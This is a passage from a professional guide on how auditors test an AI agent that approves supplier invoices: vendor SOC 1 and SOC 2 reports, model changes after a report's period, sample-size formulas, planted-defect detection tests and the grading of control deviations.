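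Storing the records is cheap. If each invoice generates 1 MB of documents and log entries, the company adds 120 GB a year. At an assumed two cents per gigabyte per month, keeping one year's records for seven years costs about $200. The staff time needed to protect and search them will cost far more.

The contents of the logs are the bigger problem. Khan and Kumar K S found text that looked like passwords or access keys in 1,326 records, spread across 16 of the 45 sessions. Anyone who can read such a log may be able to use them, so the software should remove them before saving the log. Invoices from self-employed suppliers also contain names, addresses and bank details. In the European Union, data protection law forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires, so a company needs a reason for the retention period it chooses.

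Khan and Kumar K S's own log avoids the problem by storing only events and fingerprints, with no content, and is 20% of the size of the original logs. An auditor could use it to show that nobody had changed the sequence of events, but could not use it alone to check an invoice. The company can combine the two approaches by keeping each document once, in a store with restricted access, and putting only its fingerprint in the log. When the retention period ends, the company deletes the document, and the chain of fingerprints stays intact.

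Short values need extra protection because someone could identify an eight-digit bank account number from its fingerprint by trying all 100 million possibilities. The software should therefore add a secret random value before it calculates the fingerprint. The company then deletes the random value along with the document.

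## Agents supplied by vendors and what their assurance reports cover

A company that buys its agent may hold few of these records. Suppose the company in the invoice case gets its agent as a feature of its ERP system. The ERP vendor writes the agent's instructions and decides when to change them. A cloud host runs the vendor's software, and a model provider supplies the language model that reads each invoice. The company usually has a contract only with the vendor, so its auditor may have to go through the company and then the vendor to find out what the model provider has changed.

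KPMG warns that customers may be unable to see or control important safeguards over a vendor's model. It advises customers to settle who is responsible for each risk before switching the agent on.

### Three ways to get evidence about a provider

AS 2201 has rules for service organisations, which are outside providers whose services form part of a company's information system. A provider's agent that approves invoices for payment is such a service, so the provider's activities count as part of the company's ICFR. The PCAOB requires the auditor to understand the provider's relevant controls and the company's own controls over the provider. The auditor then needs evidence that the controls that matter to the opinion are working, and can get it in three ways.

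A customer's auditor usually checks a vendor's controls by reading a report from a service auditor, an independent accountant. The service auditor examines the controls on behalf of all the vendor's customers, so the vendor doesn't have to admit hundreds of customers' auditors. Only a Type 2 report counts as evidence that the controls worked. It describes the service auditor's tests and their results, and gives an opinion on whether the controls worked over a stated period. A Type 1 report covers only the design of the controls on one date.

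The company's auditor has to check that the report covers the right period and the right software, and how the tested controls relate to the company's own. The auditor must also ask about the service auditor's reputation, competence and independence. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes a concern that some service auditors issue identical reports for different providers, with the same risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. If the tests of an AI agent look like those of ordinary software, the auditor should ask whether the service auditor considered the agent at all. The auditor is not allowed to mention the service auditor's report in the opinion on ICFR, and so takes full responsibility for relying on it.

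Alternatively, the auditor can test the company's own checks on the provider's work. The PCAOB's examples are re-performing selected items and reconciling the provider's output with source documents. This approach suits the invoice agent because the company has the invoices, orders and delivery records. A clerk who checks 100 randomly chosen approvals a week against the original documents would need about five hours, at three minutes each. The auditor can then test the clerk's work without the vendor's help, although the clerk's sample has to be large enough to show how often the agent is wrong.

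The auditor can also test controls at the provider. A small software vendor might agree to this, but a model provider with millions of customers is unlikely to admit one customer's auditor. A visit would be most useful for seeing how the provider approves changes and restricts access, since the auditor can test the agent's accuracy on the company's invoices at the company.

### SOC 1, SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001

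In the United States, most service auditors' reports are System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports, which follow AICPA standards. AICPA's *Reporting on an Examination of Controls at a Service Organization* (2025) is the guide to SOC 1, the report on controls likely to matter to customers' ICFR. Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* explains that SOC 2 covers the security, availability and processing integrity of a provider's systems, and the confidentiality and privacy of the information in them. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities and risk assessments.

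| | SOC 1 | SOC 2 | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the examiner look at? | Controls relevant to customers' financial reporting | Controls over security and any of the other four subjects that the provider includes | The provider's system for managing AI |
| Over what period? | Type 2: a stated period, often 6 to 12 months. Type 1: one date | The same two types | Certificates usually last three years, with yearly follow-up audits |
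| Who examines it? | An independent CPA | An independent CPA | A certification body, ideally an accredited one |
| Does it cover the accuracy of output? | Only if a control objective does, and then through tests of controls | Only if the provider includes processing integrity, and then through tests of controls | No |

None of the three gives an error rate for the customer's own invoices. SOC 1 comes closest to what the auditor needs because it is organised around control objectives, which state what the provider's controls should achieve. An objective for the invoice agent might be that it approves only invoices that agree with the order and the delivery record.

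KPMG tells customers to find out whether the vendor's SOC 1 report has separate control objectives for agents or covers them under broader objectives for the ERP system. Vendors generally share these reports only with customers and their auditors, so each company has to check its own vendor's report. A broad objective such as "changes to the application are tested and approved" could cover a new model, but only if the vendor treats a new model as a change to the application. The auditor can check whether the service auditor's sample of changes included a new model.

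The number of cases tested also matters. A service auditor who treated the agent as an ordinary automated control may have tested only one invoice of each kind. Even if the report gives a favourable opinion, it would then have the same weakness as a test of one by the company's own auditor.

The provider may also use AI to perform the controls that the report describes. KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting* lists control operation, software development and monitoring among the tasks for which providers increasingly use AI. If an agent at the ERP vendor approves software changes, the service auditor has to answer the same questions about that agent as the company's auditor does about the invoice agent.

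Model providers' reports often concern security. According to a summary on stateofai.pages.dev, Anthropic's SOC 2 Type 2 report covers its programming interfaces, web applications and audit logging, and Microsoft reissues the SOC 2 report on its Azure cloud twice a year, each time for the previous 12 months. The summary also lists an OpenAI SOC 2 report for January to June 2025 and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. An auditor could use such a report when assessing who can get into the provider's systems, but it would not show that the model reads quantities correctly.

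### AICPA guidance on AI in these reports

Service auditors have had little official guidance on AI. Schellman, a firm that performs SOC examinations, still wrote in the April 2026 update to *What Does the AICPA Require of Artificial Intelligence?* (2023) that the AICPA had issued nothing authoritative. Schellman advises against using AI for direct support in producing financial statements, because the statements need a correct answer every time and AI often gives a "best guess". That test is stricter than the one for ICFR, which has to provide only reasonable assurance.

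In a practice aid issued in October 2026, the AICPA tells auditors to find out early in an audit how far the company relies on AI in its financial reporting (Bacudo, 2026, *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*). This includes indirect reliance through other business functions, which the company may easily overlook when the AI is a feature of software it already uses.

The AICPA also proposed new criteria for SOC 2, which would add AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation and data poisoning (the corruption of a model's training data) as points for organisations and auditors to consider (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). The consultation runs until 15 January 2027, and the criteria would apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027. SOC 2 reports for 2026 therefore don't have to address these points. A second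 draft concerns how a provider describes its system (isaacobannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). Neither draft sets objectives for a SOC 1 report, and the IAASB's ISA 402 is not due for revision.

### Checks the report assumes the customer performs

A favourable SOC 1 report may hold only if the customer performs certain checks, called complementary user entity controls, that the provider's system is designed to depend on. For ordinary ERP software, a typical check is removing the access of employees who leave. AS 2201 requires the auditor to evaluate whether the customer performs these checks when, according to the report, the control objectives might depend on them.

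KPMG expects these checks to matter more as vendors build AI into their software, and expects people to perform many of them. Suppose the assurance report on the invoice agent depends on the customer comparing every approval with the order and delivery record before payment. Those comparisons would take the 6,000 hours a year that the company bought the agent to save. If the accounts-payable manager only skims the afternoon list, the company isn't performing that control, and the auditor can't use the report to conclude that the company pays only for goods it received, even if every control at the vendor worked.

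The company should therefore read this part of the report before it buys the agent. It can list each assumed check, name the employee who performs it and keep evidence that the employee did so. The auditor tests the important checks in the same way as the company's other controls.

### How a model provider can fall outside the report

A vendor can also rely on another company to perform part of its service. In a SOC 1 report, that company is a subservice organisation if its part of the service is likely to matter to customers' ICFR. The vendor can include the subservice organisation's controls in the examination or use a carve-out, which names the organisation but leaves its controls out of the description and the tests.

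If the ERP vendor carves out the model provider, the service auditor may find that all the vendor's controls worked even though nobody has examined how the provider changes or protects the model. The report should state which controls the vendor assumes the provider has. If the vendor treats the provider as an ordinary supplier, the report may not mention it at all. An auditor relying on the report should ask which model the agent uses before concluding that the report covers the whole service.

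Forvis Mazars' *2024 SOC 1 updates considerations* (2024) explains that, under the AICPA's updated SOC 1 guide, the vendor's description should include the controls it uses to monitor subservice organisations. Monitoring can mean regular reports and meetings, or reading a subservice organisation's SOC report or certificate. These may not be enough for a model provider, because the vendor would not learn from a certificate that a new model had started to read boxes as units. The vendor would be more likely to find out if it ran test invoices whenever the model changed, and the service auditor could test whether it did so.

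KPMG advises customers to obtain the reports of any significant subservice organisations as well. For a model provider, this may be a SOC 2 report, which can help with security but was not designed to cover invoice matching. If neither the vendor's report nor the model provider's covers the model's effect on approvals, the auditor has to get that evidence from the vendor's tests or the company's own invoices.

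### When the vendor changes the model after the report ends

Suppose the ERP vendor's SOC 1 report covers the 12 months to 30 September 2026 and finds no problems. On 15 November, the vendor moves the agent to a new model. The company's financial year ends on 31 December.

| Part of the year | Model | Invoices | What the report covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January to 30 September | Old | 90,000 | The vendor's controls in this period |
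| 1 October to 14 November | Old | 15,000 | Nothing in this period, although the model is the same |
| 15 November to 31 December | New | 15,000 | Neither the period nor the model |

AS 2201 says the auditor "should" do more work when a significant time has passed between the end of the provider's tests and year-end. Under the PCAOB's rules, "should" obliges auditors to comply unless they can show that something else they did achieved the same objective. The standard does not define a significant time. Three months without changes might need little extra work, but the gap is hard to dismiss if it includes a switch to a new model.

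The auditor starts by asking management what has changed at the provider since September. The PCAOB suggests looking at notices from the provider, changes in its staff, reports or contracts, and errors in its processing. Management may not know about the new model, so the auditor should also read the vendor's release notes and look for a new model name in the agent's logs. The auditor must also consider whether findings from other audit work, such as a sudden fall in the number of flagged invoices, point to a change.

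Many vendors offer a "bridge letter" stating whether their controls have changed since the report, but no service auditor has tested that statement. A vendor that replaced its agent's model could truthfully write that its controls had not changed, because it approved the new model under the same change procedure as before. The auditor should therefore ask specifically whether the models, prompts or tools have changed.

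Next, the auditor decides whether to get more evidence about how the controls operate. AS 2201 lists four factors: the time elapsed, the importance of the provider's work, any errors already found in its processing, and the nature of the changes. The agent alone approves about 97% of the invoices, and a new model can affect all of those approvals. Even if nobody has found an error, the auditor needs more than management's answers and a letter.

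Under the standard, the auditor can evaluate checks that management has already made, contact the vendor through the company, ask for a service auditor to do extra work, or visit the vendor. The vendor's test results from before and after the change would help, especially if they break down errors by type of defect. But the vendor ran those tests on its own invoices and used its own definition of a serious error.

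The most direct evidence about the invoice agent comes from matching a sample of approvals made after 15 November against the company's own orders and delivery records. The new model handles about 300 defective invoices by year-end, which is enough to test, but a random sample of approvals would contain few of its mistakes. The company can add test cases with known answers. The ICFR opinion depends mainly on this work because the new model is the one running on 31 December.

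For 1 October to 14 November, logs that show the same configuration, together with a smaller sample of approvals, may be enough. The auditor needs this evidence only for the audit of the financial statements, and can instead check more invoices from that period directly.

If the vendor won't say when it switched models, the auditor can't separate the two groups and has to test the whole quarter as though the model might have changed at any time. Waiting for the vendor's next SOC 1 report would not help if it covers the 12 months to 30 September 2027, because it would arrive long after the company has to publish its 2026 accounts.

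### What AI certificates add

Vendors of accounting software have begun to obtain certificates specifically for AI agents. BlackLine, which sells software for reconciliations and closing the books, calls itself the first "agentic financial operations platform" certified under AIUC-1, according to *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026). AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company.

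Fieldguide (2026), which sells an AI platform for audit and advisory work, presents the vendors' case for AIUC-1 certification. Certification involves testing an agent at least once a quarter, with thousands of scenarios based on real incidents and designed to make it misbehave. Schellman, an authorised AIUC-1 auditor, adds that a common standard can spare vendors and customers the delay of a separate risk assessment for every purchase. Both companies benefit commercially from certificates, but tests of how an agent behaves are still useful because a SOC 1 report might contain none and an ISO/IEC 42001 audit mainly covers how the provider manages AI.

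KPMG says certificates can help a company assess a vendor's risks and governance, but generally do not directly address the points in a process where errors can arise or the IT risks that matter to ICFR. It advises customers to check a certificate's scope and limitations, the reputation of the framework and the certifier, and whether the work was an examination under AICPA standards.

KPMG's view fits the invoice case better. An agent could resist every hidden instruction in a supplier's note and still count five boxes of 80 bolts as 500 bolts instead of 400. A certificate may help the company choose between two vendors, or show the auditor which attacks someone has tried, but it can't replace tests of how well the agent matches invoices. With quarterly tests, a new model could also run for up to three months before anyone tested it.

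In October 2026, the AICPA launched an assurance certification with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The certification combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, according to *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026). An auditor who receives this certificate from an ERP vendor should still ask for the SOC 1 report, because that is the report that covers controls over customers' financial reporting.

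## How many cases to test, and which ones

A vendor's reports and certificates don't show how often the agent is wrong about this company's invoices, so the auditor has to test some invoices. Testing just one isn't enough, because an agent can treat similar invoices differently. Auditors already have sample sizes for controls that clerks perform. Samples of those sizes show whether the agent and the software around it ran as designed, but they reveal almost nothing about whether the agent catches defective invoices.

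### The sample size when no deviation turns up

In audit sampling, a deviation is a tested case in which the control did not work as designed, and the tolerable rate is the highest share of deviations the auditor will accept. Suppose the tolerable rate is 5%. If the true rate is also 5%, each randomly chosen invoice has a 95% chance of being clean, and the chance that n invoices are all clean is 0.95^n. The auditor wants a sample large enough to make that result unlikely. For 95% confidence, its chance must be no more than 5%. In general:

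(1 − tolerable rate)^n ≤ 1 − confidence

n = ln(1 − confidence) ÷ ln(1 − tolerable rate), rounded up

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For 95% confidence and a tolerable rate of 5%, the result is 58.4, so the auditor tests 59 invoices.

| Confidence | Tolerable rate | Sample size with no deviations | Time at three minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 22 | About 1 hour |
| 90% | 5% | 45 | About 2 hours |
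| 95% | 5% | 59 | About 3 hours |
| 95% | 1% | 299 | About 15 hours |

Published figures are close to these. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on audit sampling, gives an example in which 60 items without a deviation can support a tolerable rate of 5%. The *Financial Audit Manual* from the GAO (2026), the US Congress's audit office, sets the sample at 45 items for 90% confidence. It accepts 90% because auditors also learn about a control from other work, such as walkthroughs. Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015), in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, surveyed six large firms and calculated that their policies lead to samples of 22 to 59 items. The firms typically planned for no deviations.

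Many companies use a simpler rule when they test their own controls. *Sampling theory*, by the software vendor Wolters Kluwer, gives the usual sample sizes as 2 cases for a monthly control, 8 for a weekly one and 30 for one that operates daily or more often. Even if a company tests 30 cases and finds no deviations, the true deviation rate could still be as high as 9.6% at 95% confidence, according to a table from the AICPA's sampling guide reprinted in McGraw Hill's *EXHIBIT EB.1 Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*.

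An auditor who expects a few deviations should plan a larger sample. At 90% confidence and a tolerable deviation rate of 5%, the GAO allows one deviation in 78 items, two in 105 and four in 158. A larger sample that allows some deviations makes the auditor less likely to reject a good control. If the true deviation rate is 1%, an auditor who tests 45 items and allows no deviations will reject the control 36% of the time, compared with 18% for one who tests 78 items and allows one deviation.

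### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that the population is large and that every item has the same chance of selection. The GAO applies its table to populations of more than 5,000, but says a smaller population makes little difference unless the sample exceeds about a tenth of it. The formula therefore works for 120,000 invoices, but not for the 12 account reconciliations an agent performs in a year.

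Random selection needs a complete list, so the auditor should draw the sample from the ledger and not from the agent's log, which may omit invoices. Five of the firms that Christensen and colleagues surveyed also allow haphazard selection, in which an auditor picks items without a system. An auditor testing an agent's work has little reason to do this, because a spreadsheet can select invoices at random in seconds. When the evidence for a selected item is missing, the PCAOB ordinarily expects the auditor to count that item as a deviation.

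Auditors also tend to assume they are testing one stable process. A random sample gives a fair estimate of the average deviation rate even if errors are concentrated in a few places, but it does not show that every group of invoices has that rate or that the rate will stay the same after the sample period.

This matters more for an agent, because it can be nearly perfect on most invoices and wrong on every invoice of one kind. Suppose a supplier introduces a new template, and the agent misreads and approves all 600 of that supplier's invoices, although none of the goods arrived. Together, these errors are large enough to be material, but a random sample of 59 from the year's invoices would miss all 600 about 74% of the time. A sample with no errors would still not mislead the auditor about the overall error rate, since the 600 invoices are only 0.5% of the total.

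### How a useless agent can pass

Because 2% of the company's invoices are defective, a random sample of 60 contains only 1.2 defective ones on average, and about 30% of such samples contain none (0.98^60). If the agent approved every invoice, the auditor would find no mistakes in those samples.

A larger sample would not solve the problem at the usual tolerable rates, because an agent that approves everything would wrongly approve only 2% of invoices, well below a tolerable rate of 5%. When auditors set that rate, the PCAOB tells them to consider that a deviation does not always cause a misstatement. For example, a payment without the required signature may still be for a genuine debt. Here, however, each wrong approval lets a defective invoice through. If 5% of the invoices were for goods that never arrived, they would be worth $30 million, ten times materiality.

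The auditor could instead set the tolerable rate at 0.5%, or 600 wrong approvals a year, which is the number that could reach materiality. If the auditor allows no errors, the test requires 598 invoices. But the agent in the invoice case, which wrongly approves 240 a year, would fail that test about 70% of the time. To give it a good chance of passing, the auditor could check about 2,630 invoices and allow up to seven wrong approvals, which would take more than 130 hours.

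It is more efficient to use two tests, each designed for a different question.

| | Operation sample | Detection test |
|---|---|---|
| What does it test? | Whether the agent and its surrounding systems processed invoices as designed | Whether the agent flags defective invoices |
| Which cases? | Real invoices chosen at random | Invoices with planted defects, mixed with sound ones |
| What counts as a failure? | For example, a missing log entry, an unapproved configuration or a flag that did not stop payment | The agent approves a defective invoice |
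| How many? | 59 for 95% confidence and a 5% tolerable rate | For example, 150 with defects and 300 without |

The auditor should still match the 59 invoices in the operation sample against their orders and delivery records. Any wrong approval this reveals is important, even though finding none proves little.

The auditor needs a separate sample to test the work of the clerks who review flagged invoices. A random sample of 60 from all the invoices would contain, on average, fewer than two that the agent had flagged. The auditor can instead draw 59 from the 3,336 flagged invoices. That population is below the GAO's 5,000, but the sample is less than 2% of it, so the formula still works well.

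### Planting defects

Suppose the auditor gives the agent 150 invoices with planted defects and it catches them all. At 95% confidence, its miss rate for defects like these is below about 2% (1 − 0.05^(1/150)). This rate is a share of defective invoices, not of all invoices. If 2% of invoices were defective, the auditor would need to check about 7,500 randomly selected invoices to find 150 real defects.

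The agent in the invoice case misses 10% of defects, so it would miss about 15 of the 150, and the auditor could conclude with 95% confidence that its true miss rate was no more than about 15%. At 15%, it would miss 360 invoices a year, or $1.8 million if none of the goods arrived. This leaves some room below materiality for the clerks' mistakes, so a test can be useful even if the agent misses some defects. The auditor should decide before the test how many misses to allow.

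The 150 cases also have to cover different types of defect, and the conclusion about each type is weaker than the conclusion about the whole set. If 90 cases are for goods that never arrived, 30 for short deliveries and 30 for overcharges, the table in McGraw Hill gives upper limits for a perfect score of 3.3% for the first type and 9.6% for each of the other two. It makes sense to use the most cases for missing deliveries, because each of those errors costs ten times as much as a $500 overcharge.

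The test set should also include sound invoices, because an agent that flagged every invoice would catch all 150 defects. Ghanem and Al-Bander want detection rates and false-flag rates "reported together or not at all". COSO expects companies to increasingly judge AI systems by several tolerances instead of a single pass or fail. For the invoice agent, these could be a maximum miss rate for each type of defect and a maximum share of sound invoices flagged.

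### Choosing the cases

Document format can greatly affect accuracy. In one of COSO's examples, a tool that extracted contract clauses was accurate on clean PDFs but much less accurate on scanned faxes. In the earlier example of an agent that misses more defects on handwritten invoices, testing only typed invoices would give a miss rate of 5% when the true rate is 10%. The auditor can test the formats in their real proportions, or test more of the difficult ones and weight the results afterwards.

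Languages and number formats need their own test cases. On a German invoice, "1.500" usually means 1,500, but an agent that usually handles American invoices may read it as 1.5. COSO describes a tool for finding duplicate supplier records that stopped working when the company added suppliers in a local currency format.

Other cases should fall at a threshold or just on either side of it. If the agent may approve invoices only up to $10,000, the auditor can test $9,999, $10,000 and $10,001. For quantities, a bill for 101 units when 100 arrived tests the rule better than a bill for 200. The auditor should also include problems that models have missed in published tests, such as a delivery that belongs to another order.

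Four types of defect, four formats, three languages and three sizes of amount make 144 combinations, so 150 cases allow only about one for each, which is very little evidence about any of them. Software testers often make sure that every pair of features appears together at least once, which here takes as few as 16 cases. The auditor can use the remaining cases for the combinations that are most common or could cost the most.

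A practical way to make a test case is to copy a real sound invoice, with its order and delivery record, and change one fact. The unchanged copy can serve as one of the sound cases. Two people should independently work out the right answer for each case and discuss any disagreement. If three of the 150 answers they agree on are wrong, those errors alone can move the measured miss rate by two percentage points, as much as the limit the test was meant to establish.

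Most of these cases should run on a test copy of the agent that has the same configuration as the live one and uses frozen copies of the company's records. A few can go through the live system, with a separate block on payment, to check that a flag reaches the accounting system and the clerk. The auditor should remove these live test cases from the accounts afterwards.

### Why planted cases may be too easy

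People can plant only the defects they think of. They also tend to change one clear fact on an otherwise tidy invoice, whereas a dishonest supplier tries to make everything look consistent. Defects from the company's past are more realistic, but the company knows about them only because somebody caught them, and the ones nobody caught may be harder to detect.

The 2% limit therefore applies to defects like those in the set. It applies to the company's real defects only if the set represents them well, and no formula can show that it does. The auditor can compare the set with evidence that doesn't come from the agent, such as complaints from the warehouse, suppliers' credit notes, and errors found in the direct checks of invoices. If several of these errors are of a kind missing from the set, the auditor should add that kind and test again.

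A test set can also be too hard. If half the cases are blurred scans in a rare language, the agent may fail even though it handles the company's usual invoices well. COSO suggests periodic evaluations with both historical and hypothetical data, which gives the auditor some protection against both problems. The results for the two kinds of data should be kept separate, so that a good score on invented cases does not hide a poor score on past errors.

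### Keeping the cases unseen

The people who tune the agent must not see the test cases. An agent that misses 2% of defects has about a 5% chance of catching all 150 planted defects. If staff try 20 equally good versions of the prompt on the same cases, and the versions' misses are unrelated, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is about 63%. Staff would choose that version, although it is no better than the others.

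Staff may have tuned the agent to the company's own known-answer set, so the auditor can make a new set or ask internal auditors to make one. The PCAOB allows auditors to use the work of company staff who are competent and objective, but not the work of people with little objectivity, however competent they are. The person who wrote the agent's prompt therefore should not write or grade the test.

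After a test, the auditor can tell the developers how many defects of each type the agent missed, but withhold the invoices. If the developers need an example to fix a fault, that case becomes part of their development material, and the auditor replaces it with a new one. An agent with memory could store what it learned from one test case and use it on the next, so the tester should restore the same saved memory before each case.

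### What three versions do to the count

In the year with three versions of the agent, each version may need its own samples. If the auditor wants to rely on all three and cannot treat any two as the same control, the auditor needs 3 × 59 = 177 invoices for the operation samples alone. If two versions count as one control, 118 are enough. For the opinion on ICFR at year-end, the auditor needs only the 59 from version C.

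The standards on sampling do not mention versions of an agent, but auditors can apply the questions in the GAO's guidance on companies with several locations to versions that run in different months. Under that guidance, the auditor considers whether the controls are uniform, whether people at one location can change them, how much central oversight there is, and whether each location needs a separate conclusion. If the locations are separate populations, the auditor takes a separate sample from each and evaluates it separately.

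Spreading 59 invoices across the three versions would leave about 20 for each. Even if all 20 were clean, the upper limit on that version's deviation rate would be 14% at 95% confidence, above the tolerable rate of 5%.

Even a full operation sample of 59 randomly chosen invoices would probably not reveal that version B is worse. B wrongly approved 300 of its 50,000 invoices, and the sample would contain none of those about 70% of the time. A detection test would show the difference clearly, because if planted defects are as hard to catch as real ones, B would miss about 45 of 150, compared with about 15 for A or C. Testing all three versions takes 450 runs on defective invoices, but the auditor can reuse the same 150 cases as long as the old versions are still available and nobody has tuned a later version on them.

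### When to run the same case again

In production, the agent processes each invoice once, so the test should measure how often a single run is right, averaged over many different invoices.

If the auditor can do 150 runs, testing 150 different cases is usually better than running 15 cases ten times each. Repeated runs of one case tend to give the same result, so they add little new information. If the correlation between runs of the same case is 0.8, 15 cases run ten times each are equivalent to about 18 independent runs under the formula for correlated checkers (150 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.8)).

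Repeated runs are more useful for understanding a particular case, such as whether a miss was random or systematic, or how reliable the agent is near a threshold. For an especially dangerous case, such as a hidden instruction to approve a very large invoice, 59 runs without a failure would put the failure rate for that case below 5% at 95% confidence. The result would not apply to a differently worded instruction.

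Scoring needs care when each case has several runs. Suppose the agent catches a certain defect on 60% of runs, and the tester runs it five times:

- If one catch is enough to pass, the agent passes 99% of the time.
- If the majority decides, it passes 68% of the time.
- If all five runs must catch the defect, it passes 8% of the time.

All of these differ from the agent's 60% chance in production. The auditor should use the average of the individual runs, unless the company runs the agent several times on each invoice and combines the results, in which case the test should combine them in the same way. Pass^k, the chance of success on every run, is better suited to measuring consistency than to estimating how many defective invoices get through.

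### Testing every invoice

The PCAOB's sampling standard, which took effect in 1983, assumes that examining all of the data is seldom worth the cost. Software makes a full examination much cheaper. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a shift toward assurance teams using their own agents to test whole populations continuously.

The simplest option is a program with fixed rules, which the auditor could use to look for a separate delivery record for each of the 120,000 invoices. Suppose it finds no record for 1,200 invoices, and the agent flagged 1,080 of these and approved the other 120. The agent's miss rate for this type of defect was then 10% for the year. Because the program checked every invoice, this rate has no sampling error, and the auditor doesn't need planted cases. The auditor also has a list of the 120 payments to investigate.

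The program still has the weaknesses of any fixed rule. It can produce wrong results when data is false or wrongly converted, and it does not detect defects that nobody wrote a rule for. The PCAOB warns that an auditor can apply a procedure to every item and still miss a material misstatement, because the procedure does not suit the purpose or the auditor fails to recognise the error.

A second model can look for a wider range of defects. In the earlier example, where two models each miss 10% of defects and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the second model flags 108 of the agent's 240 wrong approvals and misses 132. If it also flags 1% of the sound invoices the agent approved, the auditor has 1,272 disagreements to check, which takes about 64 hours. Checking these disagreements is a good way to find errors, but agreement between the two models does not show that the remaining approvals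 are right.

Checking the agent with a second model can even make the remaining risk look much smaller than it is. Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching and marking some, then seeing how many of a second catch have marks. An auditor might try to estimate the number of defects the same way. The agent and the second model each find 2,160 defects, and 2,052 of these are the same, so the estimated total is 2,160 × 2,160 ÷ 2,052, or about 2,274. Together they have found 2,268, which suggests that only six remain, but the actual number is 132. The estimate is too low because the method assumes that the two models' misses are unrelated, when in this example they often miss the same defects.

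This is another reason to run the planted cases through both models and count the defects both miss. Audit firms may not have such figures for the tools they already use. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a review by Britain's Financial Reporting Council, which found that none of the country's six largest firms formally monitored how their automated tools affected audit quality.

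## Judging errors, and what to do when the control cannot be relied on

Even a good agent will fail some of these tests. An agent that misses 5% of defects will miss, on average, seven or eight of 150 planted ones, and the auditor has to decide whether that is acceptable. That depends on why the agent made the errors and how large a misstatement the same cause could produce.

### From a deviation to a deficiency

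Under AS 2201, a control can be effective without working every time, because internal control provides only reasonable assurance. An auditor who finds a deviation has to decide how it affects the risk associated with the control, the amount of further evidence needed, and the conclusion about whether the control works. It generally takes less evidence to conclude that a control doesn't work than that it does, so the auditor can stop testing if the agent misses 10 of the first 20 planted defects.

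If the control doesn't work, the company has a deficiency, and the auditor must judge how severe it is. Under PCAOB rules, severity depends on whether a misstatement has a realistic chance of getting past the company's controls and how large it could be, not on whether one has occurred. Suppose the agent can't read the delivery records of a new warehouse and approves every invoice for goods sent there. The deficiency is just as severe even if all the suppliers delivered in full.

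To judge how large a misstatement the deficiency could cause, the auditor looks at the amounts exposed to it, including the volume expected in future periods. If the new warehouse opened in December and received $2 million of goods that month, but will receive $24 million next year, the auditor must consider both amounts. The auditor doesn't have to put a percentage on the probability of a misstatement. The auditor must consider together all deficiencies that affect the same account.

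### Chance, a gap in design or a fault that repeats

The Financial Reporting Council's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 330* (2022), the British edition of ISA 330, requires the auditor to make specific inquiries into any deviation and its possible consequences. Its examples of causes are changes in key personnel, seasonal swings in volume and human error, which mostly concern people. COSO lists causes that are more relevant to an agent, such as configuration errors, badly designed prompts, poor data, and model changes that bypassed the company's change procedure.

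After confirming that the expected answer was right and that the agent had the correct documents, the auditor can run the same invoice again to help narrow down the cause of the error.

| Cause | Result of 20 more runs | Example | Which other invoices may be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | The agent is usually right | It misreads a faint digit on two runs | A small share, scattered through the year |
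| A gap in design | The agent follows its instructions and is wrong nearly every time | The prompt doesn't say what to do with a partial delivery | All those the instructions fail to cover |
| A repeating fault | The agent departs from its instructions nearly every time | After an update, it takes the payment due date for the delivery date | All those with the same feature since the update |

When the error recurs, the tester can change one feature of the invoice at a time until the error disappears. An ordinary database query then finds every other invoice with that feature, and the configuration log may show when the errors began.

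Clustered errors also suggest a common cause. Suppose a sample contains three errors, all from a group of suppliers that sends 4% of the invoices. If errors were equally likely on every invoice, the chance of the other two coming from the same group as the first would be 0.16% (0.04²). But an auditor who compares dozens of features will find some clusters by chance, so it is worth testing a fresh sample from the group before drawing a conclusion.

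Management may describe an agent's error as isolated. The auditor should accept this only after the reruns and the search for similar invoices. Even a chance error is not really isolated, because the agent will make others like it on other invoices at its normal error rate.

### Two errors of very different size

Suppose a better version of the invoice agent misses 5% of the year's 2,400 defective invoices. That is 120 invoices, or $600,000 if none of the goods arrived, which is a fifth of materiality. But the auditor can only estimate this rate from a test. If the agent missed seven of 150 planted defects, the auditor could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 8.6%. At that rate, the agent would miss 207 invoices, worth just over $1 million.

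The clerks who review the flagged invoices also make mistakes. If they wrongly release one in five of the defective invoices they receive, another 456 get through, bringing the total to 576 invoices and $2.88 million, just below materiality. At a miss rate of 8.6%, the total is about $3.2 million. The auditor could therefore judge each weakness minor and still have to conclude that the two together are a material weakness.

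Now suppose the company also lets the agent assign each invoice to an accounting period. At the start of October, an update makes it use the payment due date for suppliers that allow three months to pay. These suppliers send 1,200 of the quarter's 30,000 invoices (4%), all due between January and March, so the agent records them in the next financial year. The accounts at 31 December leave out $6 million of debts, twice materiality.

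The 5% error rate is a share of defective invoices, while the 4% rate is a share of all invoices. An auditor who accepted a deviation rate of 5% for the whole quarter could have considered the faulty update tolerable.

The errors from the faulty update also all go in the same direction, so none cancel out. If the agent had instead put 1,200 invoices in the wrong year at random, about half would have moved forward and half back. At $5,000 each, the net error would usually be less than $350,000. The PCAOB points out that an account can generally be overstated by no more than the recorded amount, while an understatement can be larger. The missing debts could therefore exceed the company's recorded debts.

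A repeating fault is at least easier to correct than random errors. Once staff know the cause, they can list the suppliers with three-month terms and move all 1,200 invoices in an afternoon. The 120 defective invoices that the agent missed by chance can't be listed this way, so finding them could mean rechecking every approval.

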